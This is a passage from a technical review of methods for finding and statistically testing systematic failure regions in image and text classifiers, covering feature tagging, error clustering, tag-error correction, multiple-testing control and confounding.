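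A more realistic simulator barely narrowed the gap for head pose, but it made retraining much more effective. Retraining on SEDE's images raised accuracy on real faces by 18.7 points with the realistic simulator and by 4.5 with the simple one. Retraining on random images from the simple simulator made both of the networks tested with it worse. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that its images are less realistic and rarely include the conditions that cause failures.

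Simulators can also miss failures. SEDE could not produce rules for 5 of the 31 clusters of real failures. In four cases, all with the simple simulator, it found no settings that produced images in the cluster. In the fifth, it found images in the cluster but none that the network got wrong, possibly because the real failures involved jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. A search that began with the simulator would have given no sign of these failures, whereas SEDE at least leaves a group of unexplained images for someone to inspect.

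The opposite error is a box in which the network fails on simulated images but works on real ones. DeepHyperion's driving results and MLCSHE's results come entirely from simulators, so they can't rule this out. For head pose, Fahmy and colleagues could have checked part of each rule, because their real images come with measured head angles. For example, they could have compared the error rate on real images with the head turned more than 50 degrees to the average error rate. Their five experiments do not include this test.

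## Finding usable features for images and text

Real photographs and texts lack the named settings that simulated scenes have, and people can't interpret boxes over pixels or embedding coordinates. A box search on photographs or text therefore needs a table of readable features. These can come from existing records, tags that a second model assigns to each case, or concepts that the classifier predicts before its final answer.

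Records are the most trustworthy source of features, but they limit what people look for. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a platform for sharing model evaluations, in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* They found 17 criteria for slicing, most often the subject area of a text and its length. Only one criterion, topic, needed machine learning, and it accounted for 3 of 282 uses. The rest came from existing labels or a few lines of code. But the causes of error that researchers propose are often much harder to compute. A classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another may, for example, fail on pairs that require real-world knowledge, and no column in the data marks those pairs.

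### Tags from a second model

Yang and colleagues' tool, SemSlicer, creates such columns for text. Their example is a classifier for toxic comments that seems to flag harmless comments about Muslims. A search for the words "muslim" and "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. With SemSlicer, the user enters the criterion "Muslim", and the tool turns it into a yes-or-no question, adds a few labelled examples, and has a language model answer the question for every comment. Yang and colleagues designed SemSlicer to test a suspicion the user already has. Someone could also ask many such questions and use a box search to find combinations of answers for which the classifier often fails.

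For images, *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) also proposes the features. It asks OpenAI's GPT model how pairs of images from the dataset differ and what might make the task hard, such as occlusion. The answers cover the main object, the background and the whole image. HiBug2 then fixes a list of allowed tags for each feature and has GPT assign them to every image. Its search resembles SliceLine's, with a minimum of ten images per slice, and is about 510 times as fast as brute force for slices with four tags.

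On images of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 three-tag slices in which the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, was at least 20 points below average. One slice contained white teddy bears that were not holding anything, which ResNet18 tended to confuse with polar bears. Some of the 1,086 slices are probably noise. Even if ResNet18 were about 78% accurate on every kind of image, a slice of ten images would fall that far below average about 5% of the time by chance. The slices were still useful as a group. Adding 500 training images from the worst slices raised accuracy on separate test data from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for 500 random images.

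Readable tags also let researchers compare models. Chen and colleagues ran four object detectors on the same street scenes and took the worst tenth of each one's slices. The lists overlapped by 86% on average, compared with only 31% for three bear classifiers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the detectors fail mostly because some scenes are inherently hard, while the bear classifiers fail mostly because of their training data.

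### What wrong tags do to a box

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT sometimes assigns the wrong tag but argue that a few misplaced images don't change a slice's average. Whether they're right depends on how rare the condition is.

Suppose no sensor recorded distance or light in the pedestrian data, and a vision model tags 675 images as dark and distant. Of these, 540 really are and 135 (20%) are not. The error rate measured in the tagged group is

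$$0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 3.4\% \approx 25\% .$$

The lift falls from 6 to about 4.9, and a search would still find the region easily.

This tagger finds 90% of the images that meet the condition and wrongly tags 1.4% of those that don't. The table applies the same two rates to conditions of different sizes in a dataset of 10,000 images. The true error rate is always 30% where the condition holds and 3.4% elsewhere.

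| Images that meet the condition | Correctly tagged | Wrongly tagged | Share of tags that are right | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,250 | 108 | 95% | 29% |
| 600 | 540 | 135 | 80% | 25% |
| 100 | 90 | 142 | 39% | 14% |
| 10 | 9 | 143 | 6% | 5% |

When a condition is rare, nearly all the data lie outside it, so making it rarer hardly changes the number of wrongly tagged images. With 100 true cases, most images in the slice are ordinary. With ten, the slice's measured failure rate is only slightly above average, even though the classifier fails almost nine times as often under the condition as elsewhere.

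Combining tags makes this worse. If the "dark" and "distant" tags are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, only 64% of the images with both tags belong in the box. The measured error rate is then about 20%.

The tagger and the classifier may also do poorly on the same images. If the tagger misses the murkiest scenes, where the classifier does worst, the slice excludes them and the measured failure rate drops further.

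### The Fraunhofer method

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, developed a search at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS that tries to correct for wrong tags. It has four steps:

1. Experts choose the features and their possible values in advance, based on the system's operational design domain. For pedestrians, these include age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur.
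2. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, tags each image with the value whose description fits best. It receives no extra training for this task, which is known as zero-shot tagging.
3. People check 60 images per value to estimate how often the tag is right.
4. SliceLine searches for slices with one or two conditions, once with the measured error rates and once with corrected ones. The method then merges the two lists.

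For the correction, let $e_T$ be the measured error rate among tagged images and $e_U$ the rate among untagged ones. Let $p_T$ be the share of tagged images that meet the condition, and $p_U$ the share of untagged images that don't. If tagging mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, the true error rate under the condition is

$$e_S = \frac{p_U\, e_T - (1 - p_T)\, e_U}{p_T + p_U - 1} .$$

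In the pedestrian example, 60 of the 9,325 untagged images are dark and distant, so $p_U = 99.4\%$ and $e_U = 3.6\%$. The formula gives

$$\frac{0.994 \times 24.7\% - 0.2 \times 3.6\%}{0.8 + 0.994 - 1} \approx 30\% ,$$

which is the true rate. In practice, checking 60 images leaves a standard error of about 5 points in $p_T$, so the corrected rate would typically fall between 28% and 32%. For the condition with 100 true cases, it would fall between about 26% and 35%.

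If the denominator is close to zero, the tag carries almost no information about the condition, so the method discards the slice. For slices with two conditions, it combines the estimates for the separate tags, since checking every pair by hand would take too long.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic table of 200,000 rows with nine yes-or-no features, planted weaknesses and artificial tagging mistakes. With good tags, the search found essentially the same slices as a search with perfect tags, whether or not the correction was used. With poor tags, the uncorrected search found only a few of the roughly 30 weak slices, while the merged list included most of them along with some false ones. But the artificial mistakes were random, so the formula's main assumption was guaranteed to hold.

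They also tested it on real photographs, using a vision transformer, a widely used type of image network. They checked whether it recognised a person in each of 202,599 celebrity portraits. It did so 94.4% of the time, but it often classified people in hats as "artifact". People had already labelled the portraits for hats, beards and so on, so Gannamaneni and colleagues could compare the estimates with the true rates:

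| Slice | Measured error rate | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |

Across the seven highest-ranked slices, the measured rates were too low by an average of 16 points, while the corrected rates were off by an average of 10 and were usually too high. The top seven slices in the merged list included the six that were actually worst. All seven involve hats, so they describe one weakness in several ways. Without the correction, the top slice was people with hats and pale skin, a feature that CLIP tags badly.

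### Weaknesses in driving and railway models

Gannamaneni and colleagues then searched for conditions under which three models miss pedestrians. Two of the models are public, and an industrial partner trained the third, a railway model. For each model, the table shows the worst of its top five slices and the less reliable of the tags that CLIP assigned for that slice.

| Model and data | Average error rate | Slice | Corrected error rate | Least reliable tag |
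|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k street scenes | 5.7% | Not blurry, occluded | 22% | Not blurry (48% right) |
| SETR, Cityscapes street scenes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10% | Dark skin (55% right) |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 railway scenes | 64% | Young, dark skin | 100% | Young (42% right) |

Nearly half of the Cityscapes images tagged as showing someone with dark skin don't show one, so the much higher rate of missed pedestrians in images with that tag is not yet a measurement of the rate for pedestrians with dark skin. The result is still a good reason to label those images by hand and recalculate the rate, because a real difference that large would be serious.

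The first result is weaker still. All of the top five slices for Faster R-CNN include "not blurry", and it would be odd if sharp images were harder. CLIP's "blurry" tag on these data is right 71% of the time, so the denominator of the correction is $0.48 + 0.71 - 1 = 0.19$. The correction therefore widens the measured gap between sharp and blurry images about fivefold, including any part due to chance. The published gap for the railway slice is 46 points above an average error rate of 64%, which implies a corrected error rate of 110%. Gannamaneni and colleagues apparently capped this at 100%.

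Gannamaneni and colleagues also removed small pedestrians before these searches. CLIP and human checkers can't reliably judge age or clothing from a few pixels, and the researchers expected size to dominate the results. They argue that distant pedestrians matter less for safety because the vehicle has more time to brake. This filter would have removed much of the failure region in the pedestrian example. If the vehicle's sensors record distance and light, those features need no tagging, so an engineer could search them separately on the full data.

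### Grouping errors before describing them

The methods described so far name the features first and then look for combinations where the classifier does badly. An older approach groups errors in an embedding and describes the groups afterwards. The best-known example is Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022), which embeds each image with CLIP and looks for clusters of similar images that have the same correct label and receive the same prediction. It then searches a collection of phrases for one that matches each cluster.

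Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, replace the clusters with a network of neighbours. Their method, MCSD, links each image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding. It then looks for a set of images with high losses and many links to each other. Let $l_i$ be the classifier's loss on image $i$, and let $q_{ij}$ be 1 if image $j$ is one of the nearest neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise. MCSD gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

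$$\sum_i w_i l_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the links and $\alpha$ the maximum size of the group. The links allow a group to follow a long or curved shape in the embedding, which a box on the same coordinates would fit badly.

Researchers usually test these methods by planting a weakness and measuring *Precision@10*, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the planted region. Depending on the type of weakness, MCSD scored between 47% and 61% on a standard benchmark, and Domino scored between 36% and 53%. But MCSD returns only a set of images, so someone still has to work out what they have in common.

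Medical images often come with written reports and scanner data, which can help find failures. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extend Domino to embed all three. They planted three weaknesses in chest X-ray classifiers: a false association between medical devices and healthy lungs, too few side views in the training data, and wrong training labels for frontal views. The table shows Precision@10 for several combinations of inputs. The last row gives the share of all misclassified images that have the planted feature.

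| Information embedded | Devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Metadata only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata alone did best on side views because the scanner records the view. It did worst on wrong labels, where more than half of the runs produced no valid group. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues report the best of up to five groups in each run, and picking the best group requires knowing the planted feature.

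The explanations come from words that are more common in the reports and metadata of misclassified images than in those of correctly classified ones. With the wrong labels, the most distinctive word was "portable". The planted feature was the frontal view, and portable X-rays are usually frontal, so the word identified a related feature rather than the cause.

### Concepts the classifier itself predicts

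A tag can describe an image correctly without influencing the classifier. A *concept bottleneck model* avoids this problem because it first predicts named concepts, such as "webbed feet" or "water in the background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) uses these concepts to group and explain errors.

CB-SLICE first finds the concepts that most affect the wrong predictions. For each misclassified image, let $\hat c_i$ be the predicted probability that concept $i$ is present and $\hat y$ the predicted class probabilities. The importance of the concept is

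$$T_i = (1 - \hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{c_i = 0} \,\|\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{c_i = 1} \,\|\, \hat y) ,$$

where $D$ measures how much the class probabilities change if someone sets the concept to absent or present. The method then clusters the errors by their scores on the most important concepts and names the concepts that best distinguish each cluster. The clusters are not boxes, but a box search could use the same concepts as its features.

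In one group of errors, a model classified land birds as water birds when the background was water and it also wrongly predicted that the bird was medium-sized, as 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The background alone doesn't explain these errors, because the model got about 80% of land birds on water right. In other groups, the model got every concept right and still chose the wrong class, typically because that combination of concepts was rare in training. An engineer would fix these cases by collecting more examples of the combination.

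Konforti and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of the approaches, with planted or known weaknesses in four datasets. These are the Precision@10 scores for models that learned the concepts first and the classes afterwards:

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
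| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Spotlight is an older method that looks for dense regions of high loss in the classifier's own embedding. HiBug2 did worse than Domino on three of the four datasets, although its tags are easier to read. CB-SLICE had an important advantage, since its concepts included the features that defined the weaknesses. Konforti and colleagues coloured some digits red to plant a weakness and added "red" to the list of concepts. A developer who doesn't yet know the weakness may not have the right concept on the list. CB-SLICE also needs a concept bottleneck model, so anyone who wants to study an ordinary deployed classifier first has to build one.

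### Features that nobody recorded

The portrait data show how much a fixed list of features can miss. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Spotlight on the same vision transformer, and the worst group it found held 4,050 images, had an error rate of 92%, and accounted for 33% of all errors. The top box with perfect labels, women in hats, held 2,947 images, had an error rate of 69%, and accounted for 18% of all errors. Spotlight's group overlapped only partly with the hat slices. Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest that such groups may reflect features missing from the experts' list, but they looked through the images and could not say what united them.

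Sometimes a known feature is missing from the data. Medical images often reach a classifier without the patient's age, the camera model or any rating of image quality. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that predicts such features from the image. CAPRA calibrates its predictions on a small set of images with known metadata, so that when it gives "poor focus" a probability of 70%, the focus is poor about 70% of the time. It also gives less weight to uncertain predictions.

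The main results for CAPRA are about training, not the search for failure regions. Li and colleagues added its predicted features to five methods for improving accuracy on weak groups and tested each on eye photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations. With DPE, one of the five methods, it rose from 66.9% to 79.0% on eye photographs but only from 69.6% to 71.5% on chest X-rays. In the remaining combination, which used chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy fell and average accuracy dropped from 89.5% to 81.0%. These results suggest that the predicted features capture real differences between patients, though how much they help varies by type of image. To use CAPRA, someone must still have recorded each feature for at least some patients.

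Other features are missing because they don't fit a short list of tags. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that object detectors often fail because of how objects relate to each other, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a car. In its method, a language model writes such conditions as full sentences, and a vision model scores how well each sentence fits a part of the image. The method then checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. On the paper's own benchmark, built from real detector errors, the method's Precision@10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for earlier methods. Each sentence's score could also serve as one axis of a box.

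An embedding search can help extend the list of features. After a box search, an engineer could run Spotlight or MCSD on the errors that no box covers and look through the groups it returns. If many of the pedestrian images in one group showed condensation on the lens, a vision model could tag condensation in the rest of the data, and the next box search could include it as a feature.

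## Testing whether a region is real and whether its rule names the cause

Every feature an engineer adds to the table gives the search more boxes to try, and some of those boxes will have high error rates by chance. Before anyone restricts a vehicle or collects new training images because of a box, they need to know whether the classifier's true error rate there is above average. Even if it is, the conditions in the rule may not cause the failures.

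### How a search manufactures regions

Suppose a table has ten numeric features, each divided into ten bins. A condition on one feature can be any run of neighbouring bins except all ten, which gives 54 possibilities. There are 45 pairs of features, so the number of boxes with two conditions is

$$45 \times 54^2 = 131{,}220 .$$

If the errors are unrelated to every feature and someone tests every box at the 1% level, about 1,312 boxes will pass by chance. The number is somewhat lower if many boxes are small, because error counts are whole numbers and fewer than 1% of small boxes pass as a result. An eleventh feature would add another 29,160 boxes to test.

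Take one box with 40 images, of which the classifier got 8 wrong, when its overall error rate is 5%. The usual test asks how often a box with an ordinary error rate would contain at least that many errors:

$$P(X \ge 8) \approx 0.0007, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(40,\ 0.05) .$$

The hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the 40 images coming from a fixed test set, gives almost the same answer. If an engineer had suspected this box before looking at the data, a p-value of 0.0007 would be strong evidence.

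A search over many boxes can find one with a high error rate by chance. Imagine a test set of 4,000 images and a classifier with a 5% error rate. The images have ten unrelated features, each divided into ten bins with equal numbers of images. A box that covers one bin on each of two features holds about 40 images, and there are 4,500 such boxes. If the errors fell at random, about three of these boxes would still contain eight or more. The search would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one box with a density of at least 20% and a lift of at least 4, even though the classifier has no failure region.

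Acting on such regions can make a model worse. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes experiments that trained a model on 500 credit records while penalising gaps in accuracy between about 32 overlapping groups of people. Almost none of the gaps were distinguishable from noise. When a heavily weighted penalty applied to all of them, the model's log loss rose from about 0.53 to about 0.69, no better than giving every record a probability of 50%. The loss stayed near 0.53 when the penalty ignored gaps within the range of noise.

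### Why the measured density is too high

Real regions also look worse on the data used to find them than they really are, because the search tends to select boxes whose measured error rate happens to exceed their true one, and it places their edges to include nearby errors and exclude nearby correct cases.

The effect is largest for small boxes. With a true error rate of 5%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points for a box of 40 images and 0.9 points for a box of 600. The worst of 4,500 ordinary boxes would therefore show an error rate of 20% or more if each held 40 images, but about 8% if each held 600. A list sorted by density will have the least reliable estimates at the top. PRIM's quasi-p-values have the same flaw.

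### Held-out data

The simplest remedy is to set the box's boundaries first and then count its errors on held-out data. The binomial test is valid on that data and needs correcting only for the number of boxes carried over from the search. If an engineer carries over ten, each has to pass at 0.5% instead of 5% to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. In the tests of SubROC, only one of the top five slices from the basic search passed on separate data.

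Splitting the data leaves the search with fewer errors. If an engineer splits the 10,000 pedestrian images in half, the search will have about 250 errors instead of 500. The pedestrian box would still stand out, with about 300 images and 90 errors in each half, but a region with 40 images would have only 20 in each half.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied models that generate text and images. They looked for patterns of behaviour rather than boxes. One example is a tendency to draw orange cats when a user asks for cats in kitchens. In existing methods, a language model looks at examples and proposes patterns, and between 40% and 95% of the patterns these methods reported were false. Madras and colleagues then used half of the query budget to search for patterns and the other half to test them on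 fresh queries. This lowered the false discovery rate to about their 10% target, but it also reduced the number of true patterns found by an average of 36%.

Held-out images also become less useful as an independent test if a team retrains the classifier, checks the same images again and changes the boxes in response. When the data are split, all the images from one drive, or from one patient in medical data, should go into the same set. Consecutive video frames show the same pedestrian in almost the same position, so if half of them go into the held-out set, a chance cluster of errors will appear to replicate.

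### Shuffling the errors

A permutation test needs no extra cases. The engineer shuffles the error indicator among the rows and leaves the features in place, which breaks any connection between the two. They then rerun the entire search, including any choice of bins or settings, and record the best score. After 999 shuffles, the p-value for the best box in the real data is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles whose best score is at least as high}}{1{,}000} .$$

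In the example with 4,000 images, about 96% of shuffles would produce a box at least as bad as 8 errors in 40, so that box is weak evidence of a real failure region. Shuffling the errors but checking only the reported box would give the misleading 0.0007 again. The test also accounts for overlap between boxes, because the boxes overlap in the same way in every shuffle.

The drawback is computing time. At SliceLine's reported speeds, a thousand searches would take about an hour and a half on the Adult data and 29 days on the Criteo data.

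Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, object that permutation tests assume identical distributions in all groups, whereas an auditor usually wants to know only whether the averages differ. The objection applies to log loss, which can vary more in one group than another even if the averages are equal, but not to an error indicator, because two groups with the same error rate have the same distribution of zeros and ones.

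The engineer still has to decide which images to shuffle the errors among. If a classifier misses pedestrians more often than it reports pedestrians who aren't there, any box that contains many pedestrians will look bad. Shuffling separately among images with and without pedestrians removes this effect. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audits for simulated medical risk models, shuffles within outcomes for a similar reason. Frames from one video again need to stay together, or the shuffled errors will be spread more evenly than real errors are.

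### Correcting for the number of boxes

*Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. For 131,220 boxes and an overall chance of 5%, each box must reach a p-value of

$$\frac{0.05}{131{,}220} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{-7} .$$

A box with 40 images would need 12 errors to pass, an error rate of 30%. The pedestrian box, with 180 errors in 600 images, passes with a p-value below $10^{-80}$. But a real region with the same error rate and only 40 images would reach 12 errors only slightly more than half the time. Regions with lower error rates are even harder to confirm. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a box has an error rate of 10% rather than 5%, an engineer needs fewer than 200 images if they named the box in advance, but more than 800 after Bonferroni correction.

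The correction must count every box that the search could have reported, and that number is hard to state when the search is flexible. Slice Finder avoids the problem with *α-investing*, which Chung and colleagues chose because it works without knowing the number of tests in advance. The method starts with an allowance of error probability, uses some on each test, and regains some whenever a slice is significant. Slice Finder also tests large slices first and uses its whole allowance each time, because it assumes that most real problems turn up early.

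This protection is weaker than it seems, because Slice Finder tests only slices that have already reached its effect-size threshold on the same data. If the loss varies equally inside and outside a slice of 40 cases, an effect size of 0.4 implies a test statistic of at least $0.4 \times \sqrt{40} \approx 2.5$ and a p-value below 0.01. Slices that reached the threshold by chance therefore already have small p-values when they are tested, which the theory behind α-investing does not allow for.

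α-investing limits a version of the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported regions that are not real. The best-known way to control this rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and reports the first $k$ boxes, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

and $q$ is the permitted rate. Tang and colleagues use it to flag groups whose error rate exceeds a target by more than a set tolerance. They choose their groups beforehand, which makes $m$ easy to count.

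Overlapping boxes make the result easy to misread. Suppose 2,000 of the 131,220 boxes cover parts of one real failure region and all have tiny p-values. At $q = 5\%$, the threshold is then at least

$$\frac{2{,}000}{131{,}220} \times 0.05 \approx 0.00076 ,$$

so the box with 8 errors in 40 passes. About 100 other boxes may pass by chance as well. They make up only 5% of the list, as promised, but the 2,000 true entries all describe the same region. An engineer who merged the overlapping boxes could be left with one real region and dozens of false ones. It is safer to merge the boxes first and then test a short list on held-out data.

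The procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli correction works for any dependence but divides the threshold by about 12 for this many boxes. Madras and colleagues instead use *e-values*. An e-value can be thought of as the return on a one-dollar bet against the claim that nothing is wrong. If nothing is wrong, the bet returns a dollar or less on average, so a high return is evidence of a real pattern. E-values are valid under any dependence between tests, and an engineer can multiply the e-values from successive batches of fresh data, which does not work with p-values.

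deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, shows in a simulation how the choice between the two kinds of error control plays out over repeated tests. An AI system goes through 24 rounds of certification, each with 400 test cases, and should pass only if its failure rate is below 5%. About 30% of the versions fail at exactly 5%.

| Rule for the permitted error probability | Sequences with any false certification | Acceptable versions certified |
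|---|---|---|
| Halve it every round | 1% | 21% |
| Keep it the same | 23% | 94% |
| α-investing | 34% | 92% |

Halving nearly rules out a false certificate but soon rejects almost everything. α-investing limits only the share of mistakes, which was under 3%, and does not guarantee against individual ones. A team that searches for failure regions after every retraining faces the same choice. If one false region would lead to an expensive recall, the team should limit the chance of any false alarm. If each reported region only prompts someone to collect more images, a false discovery rate of 10% is probably acceptable.

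### Bounds that hold for every box

Another approach is to calculate how far the measured density could be from the true error rate in every box at once. If errors on different cases are independent, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every box $B$ in a family of $M$ boxes has a true error rate of at least

$$\bar e_B - \sqrt{\frac{\ln (M/\delta)}{2\, n_B}} .$$

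If the edges can lie anywhere, there are infinitely many boxes. But many contain the same cases, and only the number of different sets of cases matters. The *VC dimension* limits this number. It is the size of the largest set of points from which boxes can pick out every possible subset.

The VC dimension of boxes in $d$ dimensions is $2d$, meaning that $2d$ is the largest number of points for which boxes can pick out every subset. To get $2d$ such points, place two on each axis, one on either side of the origin. Each side of the box can then be moved to include or exclude one point without affecting the others. Given more than $2d$ points, choose one with the highest and one with the lowest value on each feature. Any box that contains these points, of which there are at most $2d$, also contains the rest, so no box can pick out these alone. By Sauer's lemma, boxes can therefore pick out at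 most $(en/2d)^{2d}$ different subsets of $n$ cases when $n \ge 2d$, where $e$ is about 2.718.

The table applies this to the pedestrian box, which has 600 of the 10,000 images and a measured density of 30%, at 95% confidence.

| Boxes the search could have chosen from | Margin | True error rate is at least |
|---|---|---|
| One box, named in advance | 5 points | 25% |
| 131,220 boxes with two conditions on fixed bins | 11 points | 19% |
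| Any ranges on any two of ten features | 19 points | 11% |
| Any ranges on all ten features | 35 points | no useful limit |

The first three rows all show that the error rate is well above 5%. In the last row, the data are the same, but the search was so flexible that the bound is uninformative. For a box of 40 images, the margin in the second row would be 43 points. Hoeffding's inequality is loose when error rates are low, so these figures are pessimistic. But they hold for any search within the family, even one where a person looked through the results and picked a favourite.

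### Replication

Repeating the whole study independently protects against false findings better than any correction. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, use replication to decide which pairs of features really interact in a predictive model. They train two models on separate parts of the data, then measure how much of each pattern in the first model reappears in the second. In French motor insurance data, the first model's strongest pattern involved vehicle age and brand, and 78% of it reappeared in the second model. The fifth strongest involved vehicle age and region, and 3% of it reappeared.

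Gao and Sun also prove that a rule based only on the reproduced share can accept patterns too weak to matter, so they require a minimum strength as well. Failure regions need a similar minimum. In a box with a million images, an error rate of 5.1% is statistically significantly higher than 5%, but the difference is too small to justify redesigning a vehicle.

To find out whether a deployed classifier has a failure region, an engineer should keep the classifier fixed and test it on new images. Retraining it on different data instead tests whether the region recurs in new versions. If it does, the training method or the task probably causes it, and future versions are likely to have it too. A region that disappears after retraining may still be real, and dangerous, in the deployed version.

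### Missing a real region

All these safeguards make it easier to miss a real region. Roy and colleagues point out that a clean audit can mean that there is no problem, that the audit examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small to reveal anything, and the printed result looks the same in each case.

The number of cases needed to clear a region is larger than many people expect. The formula that ε-ProVe uses for safe boxes applies here too. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, an engineer needs

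$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4 ,$$

or 59 cases without a single error. With one error the number rises to 93, and with two to 124. Even a region with a true error rate of 2% would get through 59 cases without an error only 30% of the time. And if the region makes up 0.5% of the images on the road, a random sample must contain about 11,800 images to include 59 from the region.

deVadoss calculates what this means for audits that look only at the average. In his example, a system passes if an audit shows with 97.5% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%, which allows at most 11 failures in 400 cases. One subgroup fails 15% of the time, three times the limit, and everyone else 2% of the time. The last column shows how many cases a random sample needs for an 80% chance of clearing a subgroup whose true failure rate is only 2%.

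| Subgroup's share of cases | Audit of 400 passes | Audit of 1,600 passes | Cases needed to clear a good subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 100% | 31,200 |
| 5% | 63% | 99.8% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 33% | 91% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4% | 9% | 1,560 |

The larger audit is more likely to pass the system, because the overall failure rate is below 5% and more cases make that clearer. An audit of 400 contains about four cases from the smallest subgroup. Clearing any group at this confidence level takes at least 72 cases without a failure, so deVadoss concludes that the audit provides no evidence about the subgroup. Four cases are indeed too few to clear it, but three failures among them would still be a good reason to look closer. Sampling the subgroup deliberately would take 312 cases instead of 31,200, but this is possible only if someone has already thought of the subgroup.

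An experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* shows how the chance of detection grows with size. The researchers generated artificial data in which a classifier recognised 85% of positive cases in the main population and 70% in certain small groups. They then tested each group separately at the 5% level:

| Positive cases in the group | Groups in which the test detected the gap |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
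| 30 | 52% |
| 120 | 95% |

With five cases, the test flagged real gaps only slightly more often than the roughly 5% of the time it would flag a group with no gap. For pedestrians, only images that contain a pedestrian count towards these totals, so a region may need several hundred images. The tests also did not correct for searching. Such a correction would raise the numbers needed, as would wrong tags.

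Roy and colleagues found a similar pattern across 15 ways of dividing patients, such as by income or insurance. How often a gap reached significance correlated more strongly with its size divided by the smallest gap the test could have detected (rank correlation 0.78) than with its size alone (0.56). Audits should therefore report the smallest detectable gap for every region they clear. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling the remaining groups unresolved and, if there is reason to suspect harm, looking at other evidence, such as how the system uses its features.

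### Real regions with misleading names

A region can pass every test so far and still have the wrong name. Consider another invented classifier with 500 errors on 10,000 images. A search returns "night", where the error rate is 12% compared with 3.25% by day. The gap is real and will reappear in any new data from the same vehicles. But some of the vehicles have an older camera, and most of the images from these vehicles were taken at night:

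| | Older camera | Newer camera |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 216 errors in 1,200 images (18%) | 24 errors in 800 images (3%) |
| Day | 72 errors in 400 images (18%) | 188 errors in 7,600 images (2.5%) |

With the same camera, the error rate is almost the same at night as by day. If a company allowed the vehicles to drive only by day, those with the older camera would still have an error rate of 18%. More training images from the newer camera at night would not help either.

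The engineer can check for this by *matching* each night image with a day image that is as similar as possible in every other recorded respect, and then comparing the error rates. Here 60% of the night images come from the older camera, so the matched day images would have an error rate of $0.6 \times 18\% + 0.4 \times 2.5\% = 11.8\%$. Matching shrinks the gap from almost 9 percentage points to 0.2.

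Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, applied this idea to simulated street scenes. They used the CARLA simulator to generate 7,394 images, with records for 24,424 pedestrians. Their network was a segmentation model, which assigns a class to each pixel rather than to the whole image. They scored it on each pedestrian by the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

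The simulator draws pedestrians from a set of ready-made 3D figures, and the network did worst on figures 9 and 23. To test whether the figures themselves were the problem, Gannamaneni and colleagues compared each of these two with the four figures on which the network did best. They paired pedestrians by distance, visibility, number of pixels, size and horizontal position, and discarded pairs that were too dissimilar. The table shows how much higher the network scored on the better figure.

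| Better figure | Figure 9, all pedestrians | Figure 9, matched pairs | Figure 23, all pedestrians | Figure 23, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
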